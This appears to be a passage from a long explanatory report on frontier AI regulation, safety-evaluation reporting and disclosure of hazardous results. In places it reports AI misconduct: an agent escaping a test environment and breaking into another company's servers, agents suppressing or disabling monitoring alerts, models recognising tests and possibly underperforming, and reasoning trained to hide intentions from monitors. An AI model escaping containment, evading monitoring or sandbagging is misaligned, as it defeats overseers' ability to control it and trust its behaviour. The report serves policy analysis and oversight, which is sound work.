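The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since pursued OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, one of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), adding that it was also monitoring the wider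 industry's compliance with California law.

Bonta sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit alleges OpenAI is a public nuisance and its safety promises were deceptive. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53's own penalty clause provides only for a fine. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

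Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to Boone, Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This strengthens the argument for making disclosure compulsory, because otherwise a company that reports its problems gives prosecutors more evidence than a rival that stays silent.

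New York's law has not yet taken effect. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

In the EU, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, left these dates unchanged. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it delayed the AI Act's separate duties for "high-risk" systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

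The Commission's August 2025 list of the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still has to comply with the Act. Signing may not make Mistral or IBM publish the safety framework that each promised in Seoul, because the code requires only companies that have a model with systemic risk to write one.

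### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can override state AI laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though the federal government can challenge the law in court. The later Executive Order 14409 deals with models that have dangerous cyber abilities and leaves the state disclosure laws in place.

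Two drafts in Congress would go further. One, proposed in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Federal law would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

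*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power that neither California nor New York has given its officials. Whether companies would have fewer obligations without the state laws would therefore depend on what Congress put in their place.

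A company could also challenge the state laws in court. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That argument would be harder to make against SB 53, because it lets developers redact their trade secrets.

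### Do these laws change anything?

There is a good case that the state laws mostly require what the leading companies were already doing. The California and New York legislatures both acknowledged in their findings that major developers already published safety frameworks. The companies still choose their own thresholds, and their existing system cards satisfy the reporting duty. Anthropic's card for the Claude 4 models, published before SB 53 passed, went well beyond the summaries the law requires.

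But according to the same findings, some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, and the releases of 2025 show why a deadline matters. Google, for example, published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. A large developer that did this now with a model covered by SB 53 would be breaking the law, even if it called the model "experimental", because the duty to publish begins when outsiders get access.

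OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Under SB 53, whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on how much computing power went into training it, regardless of the company's opinion. Outsiders usually cannot check that figure, but a company would risk much more by giving the attorney general a false one than by drawing criticism.

SB 53's requirement that companies follow their published frameworks may matter most. Before the law, a company that broke its own safety policy faced mainly embarrassment, and now it can be fined. But a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the law gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. Companies can also weaken an existing promise if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

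A fine of $1 million will not deter a company with billions in revenue, but a lawsuit might, because it could force the company to hand over internal documents, including the unredacted versions it has to keep. But the good-faith exception limits what a suit could achieve. A company that honestly and reasonably concludes that its model cannot replace a weapons specialist has not broken the ban on false statements, even if it turns out to be wrong.

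The confidential filings are a bigger change than the public ones. Before these laws, no American company had to report regularly to a state on the risks of models that only its own staff used. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Without that capacity, officials would have little means of testing the summaries they receive from companies.

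## Can readers check the companies' conclusions?

Readers can check the companies' conclusions only in part. A system card usually shows which tests a company ran and how the model scored. It rarely includes enough detail for an outsider to judge whether a better-equipped tester would have got a higher score, or to know what score would have changed the company's conclusion. Outsiders often can't repeat the tests either, because many use private questions or versions of a model that the company never releases.

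### What a reader needs to know

Suppose a company announces that its new model correctly answered 40% of the questions on a virology test, and concludes that the model does not cross the company's threshold for biological weapons. For any statement like this, Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what exactly the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Here the claim is about helping someone make a weapon, but the test only measures whether the model can answer questions, so the reader needs more information to check the conclusion.

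A sample question would help readers judge a result, because a model that can explain why an experiment failed is more worrying than one that can only recall a fact from a textbook. The number of runs matters too, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. A score of 40% on one run could be luck, but an average over twenty runs is fairly reliable.

Readers need to know how the company elicited the model's answers. A model that refused a third of the questions and got 60% of the others right would also score 40%, well below what it can do. Readers also need human scores for comparison, because 40% sounds low even if specialists average only 25%. And the company should say what result would have reversed its conclusion. If it would have called the model safe whether it scored 40%, 60% or 80%, the test didn't affect the conclusion.

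McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard based on needs like these. It has 28 items and applies to tests that use question sets about chemistry and biology. Besides the details above, the checklist covers how the testers graded the answers, how long the company had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what the results meant.

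Where these details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. They also stress that STREAM is a standard for reporting, not for testing, so a company could follow it perfectly while describing a bad test.

### How three reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard they had all helped to write. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed then available. The companies had published all three reports before STREAM existed.

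Some of the 28 items are alternatives (one set is for human graders and another for automatic ones), so Reed and colleagues counted 23. Each of 16 items was partly met by at least one report, and each of eight was fully met by at least one. The total of 16 combines the best reporting from all three companies, and no single test came close to it. For its best-reported test, Anthropic met 11 of 23 items at least partly, and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

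None of the reports met the other seven items. The most important omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have overturned the company's conclusion.

A missing detail can change what a score means. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, so readers could see only that it had improved. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Even this comparison needs care, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

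OpenAI used the easier version too. It asked o3 to pick one correct answer to each virology question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide an improvement. It did clearly explain a similar change to another test.

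In the Opus 4 report, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example. Readers could not tell whether a high score meant that the model knew facts or could plan.

Reed and colleagues sent their judgements to the three companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores. The companies agree in principle that readers should see their reasoning. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that it will publish the scope of its testing, its reasons for releasing a model and anything else that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". Anthropic has said it will release the key information except for sensitive details.

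Some of the omissions are justified, because publishing the missing details could contaminate training data or help attackers. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single sample question with the most sensitive parts removed, such as the name of a pathogen. OpenAI had already done this in 2024.

Leaving out the result that would have changed the conclusion is harder to justify, because a company can name a score without revealing any questions. The best defence is that companies weigh many kinds of evidence together, so no single score determines the conclusion. Anthropic did publish a threshold for each of its Opus 4 tests, but not how it would combine the results. Reed and colleagues propose that a company list in advance the results that would suggest a higher risk than expected, while remaining free to interpret them differently later. Mowshowitz asked in November 2026 what score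 would have put Mythos 5.2 over Anthropic's upper biology threshold, which such a list would have shown.

These scores are more than a year old and cover only chemical and biological question sets, so they do not apply to the much longer reports of autumn 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

Tests by outsiders can make up for some missing details if readers know enough about the testers. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. METR's account of its work on Opus 5.5 was better in this respect, since it covered access, payment and who could edit the text.

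Outside testers also miss what happens before they get access to a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, they often received only the final version, shortly before release. They could not see how earlier versions had behaved inside the company, or whether the company was monitoring all of them. Apollo, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. The gap it describes is real, although Apollo hopes to do this work itself and so has an interest in the proposal.

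### What the indexes measure

Two regular indexes compare companies more broadly. Stanford's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This does not prove that any particular developer became more secretive, because an average can also fall when an index adds companies or changes its questions.

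The pattern of missing information is more useful here, and it matches what Reed and colleagues found. Companies tended to disclose their evaluations but disclosed less about their methods, the involvement of outsiders and whether anyone could reproduce the results. They also said too little about the overlap between test questions and training data for a reader to tell whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a very high one.

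The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices as a whole. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of experts graded them on 37 indicators in six areas. No company scored above C+ overall, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table gives the top three companies' grades in the areas most relevant to test results, along with the overall scores reported in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

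| Company | Overall | Risk assessment (6 indicators) | Information sharing (10 indicators) | Safety frameworks (4 indicators) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- | C |

All three did better at sharing information than at assessing risk. In the panel's view, then, the leading companies are fairly open about their testing, but the testing is mediocre.

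The overall grade is weak evidence of whether a particular verdict is right, because it also reflects factors such as governance and current harms. For example, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. This finding matters a great deal for safety, but it doesn't help readers judge whether Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 properly.

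Some of the evidence comes from a survey that companies can decline to answer. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part for the first time in the December 2025 edition, out of eight that the panel graded. A company may therefore have received a poor grade partly because it did not answer the survey.

Neither index can measure whether a company's tests would have found a dangerous ability if the model had one. To find out, someone would have to run better tests on the model, or at least read the full transcripts of the company's tests. A company that published more about the same weak tests could rise in both rankings without making its conclusions any more reliable.

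### Do strong scores fit a verdict of safety?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes a newsletter about AI companies' safety practices, made a more basic complaint in June 2025. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published results in which their models often seemed to perform well, especially on biology and cyberattacks, then called the models safe without explaining why such results indicated safety. Stein-Perlman added that the companies were failing to draw out their models' full abilities and shared too little for outsiders to tell how much the tests missed.

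The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro supports the complaint. If a model matches or outperforms experts on six biology tests, readers will want to know why that is no cause for alarm. Better elicitation could only have raised the scores and made that question more pressing.

A company could still reasonably conclude that a model with expert-level scores would be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Stein-Perlman argues that the company has to explain that conclusion and support it with evidence.

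Companies have since reduced the problem by conceding some thresholds instead of arguing that their models fall below them, as Anthropic did with its lower biology threshold and OpenAI did when it rated Astra "Critical" for cyber. The objection now applies mainly to thresholds that companies say their models have not reached. For Mythos 5.2 and the upper biology threshold, Anthropic gave the kind of explanation that Stein-Perlman found missing in 2025, although that explanation rests on exercises with small groups of people.

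### A worked example: the laboratory trial

The strongest public evidence of a gap between test scores and practical help is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Novices with AI did no better at the main task than novices without it. The published report is detailed enough for readers to judge how much the trial proves.

The researchers chose at random which participants could use AI. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and a list of materials, some of which were irrelevant. To complete the core sequence, participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus.

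The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers changed the standard for success in producing a virus after the trial ended, but they did so before they knew who was in which group, and they disclosed the change. The funders, Sentinel Bio and the industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had one representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

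Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, so the AI group succeeded about a fifth less often. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

The width of that interval matters more than the 0.79. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the interval includes rates with AI from about 1.6% to 17%. The result is good evidence against AI making these novices five times as likely to succeed, but it does not rule out that AI doubled their chances, made no difference or reduced them. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate, 7.8% compared with 6.6%.

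The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. In both sets of figures, AI slightly more than doubles the success rate, which is an effect inside the interval. The forecasts were clearly wrong about how often novices would succeed, but the trial could not show whether they were wrong about how much AI would help.

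Success was so rare that the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect. The researchers calculated afterwards that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. For a tripling of the odds, the chance was 73%.

Other outcomes suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated an 85.5% probability that AI improved success on a typical task, though it was unlikely to have raised success more than 2.6-fold. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis.

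All these figures describe novices using mid-2025 models. Participants could work only during the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined group with later models might get much more help from them. But the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

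A company could accurately cite this trial as evidence that its model gives novices no meaningful help, and a critic could just as accurately cite it to say that a doubling remains possible. To settle the argument, they would have to agree on how much help is "meaningful", and Hong and colleagues note that no consensus exists. If the company had set its threshold at a doubling, readers would at least know that this trial was too small to show whether a model had crossed it.

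### When the model suspects a test

Even a well-reported test is a poor guide if the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model tends to behave.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic therefore tried to measure how often the suspicion affects a decision. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results from the Mythos 5.2 card. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's investigators linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The 43% and AISI's 96% come from different tests, so the difference doesn't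 show how often a model suspects a test without that affecting its decisions.

cheema's objection is that Anthropic published little about how those choices changed. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual in order to look safe. It might also behave worse, because it believes that nobody real can get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that an earlier Claude model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated, and they advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

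Suspicion can also distort tests of ability. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. A model can hide an ability this way, but it can't fake one it lacks. If it breaks into a simulated network, readers can be confident that it has that ability, whatever it believed at the time, but they have less reason to be reassured if it fails.

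Alarming results are therefore easier to trust than reassuring ones, but companies rely on reassuring results to conclude that a model falls below a threshold. It may also become harder to detect when a model has recognised a test, since Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing this.

A company could help by reporting separately how a model behaved when it showed signs of suspecting a test and when it did not. If the two sets of results were similar, readers could put more trust in the overall score. But in AISI's test of Mythos 5.2, the model showed no signs of suspicion in only 4% of cases, so testers would need many more runs or much more realistic tests to make the comparison.

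## When is it dangerous to publish a result?

Some of the details that would let readers check a company's conclusions could also help someone carry out an attack. Publishing is most dangerous when a result contains something an attacker can use immediately, such as a working method or an unfixed software flaw. A score alone usually reveals much less, but in a few cases it is dangerous even to publish that a model succeeded.

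### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard", and several of the categories in *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) apply to AI testing. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details, because a well-prepared team can work out the rest. For example, simply showing that a nuclear bomb was possible made others more likely to succeed in building one. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information, even if it is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and doesn't know which is the most promising, so defenders who constantly talk about viral weapons may be directing them to a promising one.

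Secrecy can also draw attention to a result. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices may conclude that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not assess how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of information. Biologists had to make that comparison the same year, after two research teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that journals publish the teams' conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

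Supporters of full publication replied that health agencies needed to know the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. There was also no working system for giving the details only to people who needed them. The board reviewed revised versions of the papers in March 2012 and changed its advice, and both papers came out in full that year. Everyone involved accepted that the information could be misused, but they disagreed about whether defenders or attackers would benefit more from it, which is also the main question about AI test results.

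### How a published evaluation could do harm

The most obvious harm comes from publishing a method. A tester who gets a model to explain how to recover a virus, or who finds prompts that defeat its safeguards, has produced instructions that others can follow. Publishing them gives them to people who could not have worked them out themselves, and they stay dangerous for as long as they work.

A specific weakness in software is just as useful to an attacker, but only until the developers fix it and users install the update, so the date of publication matters more than the content for this kind of result.

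Test results can also help attackers choose a model. A table that ranks ten models by their ability to break into networks helps governments see which are the most dangerous, but attackers can use the same table to pick one.

A result could draw attention to a route that attackers have neglected. This risk is small for the usual tests, since it is already well known that companies worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks. The risk would be larger if a company reported that its model was unexpectedly good at sabotaging a type of industrial equipment that few people had thought to protect.

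Finally, published material can end up in the training data of later models. This can spoil tests, and if the material discusses how to catch a misbehaving model, it could also teach a later model what to avoid. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains no test questions, but it discusses how a model might hide its intentions from its monitors. METR ended the document with a "canary", a unique string of characters that lets developers find a text and leave it out of training, though this works only if they look for it. The review also suggested that Anthropic explore removing discussions of scheming from its training data, so that a model would have to work out such strategies by itself.

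### How much does a score tell an attacker?

A criminal who reads that Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges learns that the model is very capable, but not which flaws it can find, how to prompt it or how to get access to it. If a model is on sale to the public, the criminal can try it. Leaving out the hacking score would hide little, because Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its general skill at coding and reasoning, and companies publish coding scores to attract customers.

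Scores in biology may be more useful to an attacker than scores in hacking. A hacker can quickly see whether an attack has worked, but a novice can't easily tell whether a model's advice about growing a virus is correct. The novice could use a ranking by an expert body to decide which model to trust, but would still have to get past that model's safeguards to get the advice.

Publishing a result is riskier when it surprises specialists. A hacking score that continues a known trend changes few people's plans, but any capable mathematician who hears that a widely trusted form of encryption has a mathematical weakness will know that it is worth searching for. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard, and it remains even if the technical details are left out.

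### Who needs the details?

The people who benefit from publication do not all need the same information. Lawmakers need to know roughly what models can do and how well the safeguards work, and they can learn both without seeing a protocol or an exploit (a working way to take advantage of a flaw). Outsiders need a company's verdict and its reasons to hold it to its thresholds. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra does not reveal how to attack a network, but it makes the protections that go with the rating much harder for the company to drop.

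Finding errors in a safety argument takes more detail, but often not detail that is dangerous to publish. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating it fully. METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. METR had seen some confidential material, but nothing in these objections would help an attacker.

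It is hard to decide what to publish because defenders often need the same information as attackers. A software company can't fix a flaw without knowing where it is. Publishing can still favour defenders in the end, since a fix protects everyone who installs it. Remedies in biology are usually slower. If a model finds a way to make a virus more dangerous, a warning may help health agencies prepare, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. The case for publishing details is therefore weaker for biological tests than for cyber ones.

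### Ways to publish part of a result

Testers can publish scores without the test questions, as AISI does, but readers then have to trust that the questions were relevant and hard enough.

A company can redact the sensitive passages of a report and still publish most of the argument. But it can use redactions to hide a weak argument or a trade secret as easily as hazardous information, and marking them shows an adversary where the valuable material was. Marking redactions is still better, because otherwise readers cannot tell how much is missing.

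Delaying publication works well when someone can use the time to fix the flaw. Until it is fixed, people who don't know about it cannot protect themselves, and somebody else may discover it. Sharing the details with trusted partners leaves fewer people unprotected, but it lets the company choose who gets protection first. Each partner also adds another way for the information to leak.

A company can also let an outsider read the full text and tell the public whether the cuts are fair. The public then has to trust the outsider, who usually depends on the company for access.

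### METR's reading of an unredacted report

METR did this for Anthropic in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that Anthropic's models take on their own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. A small team at METR had been reading the full draft and the proposed cuts since August, two months before publication.

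Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any point on which METR disagreed with the report. METR found that the redactions were fairly small and that Anthropic had marked each one in the text. The redacted material concerned how the company filters data and trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research.

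METR judged the cuts reasonable. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information, but METR's explanation was mostly about the second reason. The missing details would plausibly have helped Anthropic's competitors. METR's agreement with the cuts therefore doesn't show that the redacted passages were dangerous.

Some of the missing material did matter to the conclusion. Anthropic had confidential evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR asked the company to summarise this evidence for the public. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power. It did not publish the figure, which METR could not directly verify.

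The review also uncovered a mistake that readers of the public report could hardly have found. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

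METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's. METR could not publish the answers, and a nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. METR says Anthropic changed nothing.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three and nine, largely because Anthropic had improved its report in response. As a result, the public saw a stronger argument than Anthropic had first made, and fewer of the faults METR had found. METR has since changed its practice. For each of two reviews in 2026, it published one assessment of the report it first received and another of the corrected version, and recommended that people read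 the first.

One of these was a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again read an unredacted version, which, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, contained five passages missing from the public one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought several supporting claims were weak. It added that it would have been less confident if people had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a reviewer doesn't have before a model's release.

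A company can also stop cooperating. In a 2026 trial with several developers, METR no longer had to submit its report to them for approval. But until a developer approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without the public knowing. Developers could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR told readers about a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the trial was not designed to provide robust accountability. Outside review helps mainly when the company wants its report to be accurate.

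### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

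*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried that Mythos Preview could not only find complex flaws but also turn them into the components of an attack and combine those into a complete one.

Anthropic published the test results at once in a 244-page system card, but it reported the flaws privately to the software's maintainers and restricted the model to its partners. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before issued a system card for a model that was not commercially available.

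Anthropic mostly followed coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in computer security, when handling the flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately, waits for a fix and then publishes the details. Many researchers also give the maintainer a reason to hurry by setting a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not a fix exists.

Anthropic described three of the flaws straight away because the maintainers had already fixed them. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had tested that line five million times without detecting the problem. In the third case, the model combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete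 control of a machine.

These were a tiny fraction of the total. More than 99% of the flaws had no fix on the day of the announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. For many of them, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a document but does not reveal its contents. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had the same document in April. Until then, the public has to take the company's word that the flaws are real and serious.

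In the announcement, Anthropic promised to reveal these details once a fix was in place, but gave no deadline. This is easy to defend when one model finds thousands of flaws, because volunteers who maintain free software could not fix them all in 90 days, and publishing the unfixed ones would help attackers. But having no deadline also removes the pressure on slow maintainers. Instead of setting one, Anthropic offered $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations in April, and a $35 million fund in August to help secure open-source software.

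Coordinated disclosure offers little guidance on the model itself, because a model's skill at finding flaws can't be fixed the way a flaw can. Anthropic therefore had to decide who could use Claude Mythos and for how long. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction. Others thought it was overblown and compared it with OpenAI's decision in 2019 that GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that some critics suspected a marketing exercise or a shortage of computing power, but calls this speculation. According to the article, AISI's tests, in which the model took over a simulated company network, at least partly support Anthropic's decision.

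The fixed flaws are good evidence that the model could find serious problems that people and automated tools had missed for decades. Secrecy may have made the model sound impressive, as the critics say, but that doesn't show that the danger was invented. The flaws are weaker evidence of how long the restriction needed to last. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, so it could hope only for a head start.

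The group of trusted users has since grown. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports that the company extended the project to about 150 new organisations. It also reports that export controls made a successor, Claude Mythos 5, unavailable for a time, and that Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations once the US government approved. Defenders who rely on restricted access can therefore lose it for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August, reports that Anthropic added the model to its security product. In October, the company opened a three-tier programme to which qualifying security professionals can apply.

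### The cryptography statement of December 2026

A flaw in cryptography is harder to handle, because one mathematical method may protect millions of separate systems. Two discoveries became public within days of each other in late 2026, and the companies disclosed them very differently.

The first concerned lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that Anthropic shared its findings privately with several cryptographers in November, then published them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of respected cryptographers, assessed the work and found no practical break of any standard in use. Anthropic's proposed attack would take more computation than known attacks.

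This was close to coordinated disclosure, with independent experts in place of a maintainer, and it still caused a panic. Before the papers came out, *Nature* had speculated about a devastating breakthrough, and people had noticed the review group's new website, which promised a statement. Knodel notes the irony that many people took the existence of a group meant to give calm advice as a sign of catastrophe. Bostrom's warning about visible secrets applies even when the people keeping them act responsibly and plan to publish within days.

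The other discovery remains secret. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, explaining that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Officials said there was no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

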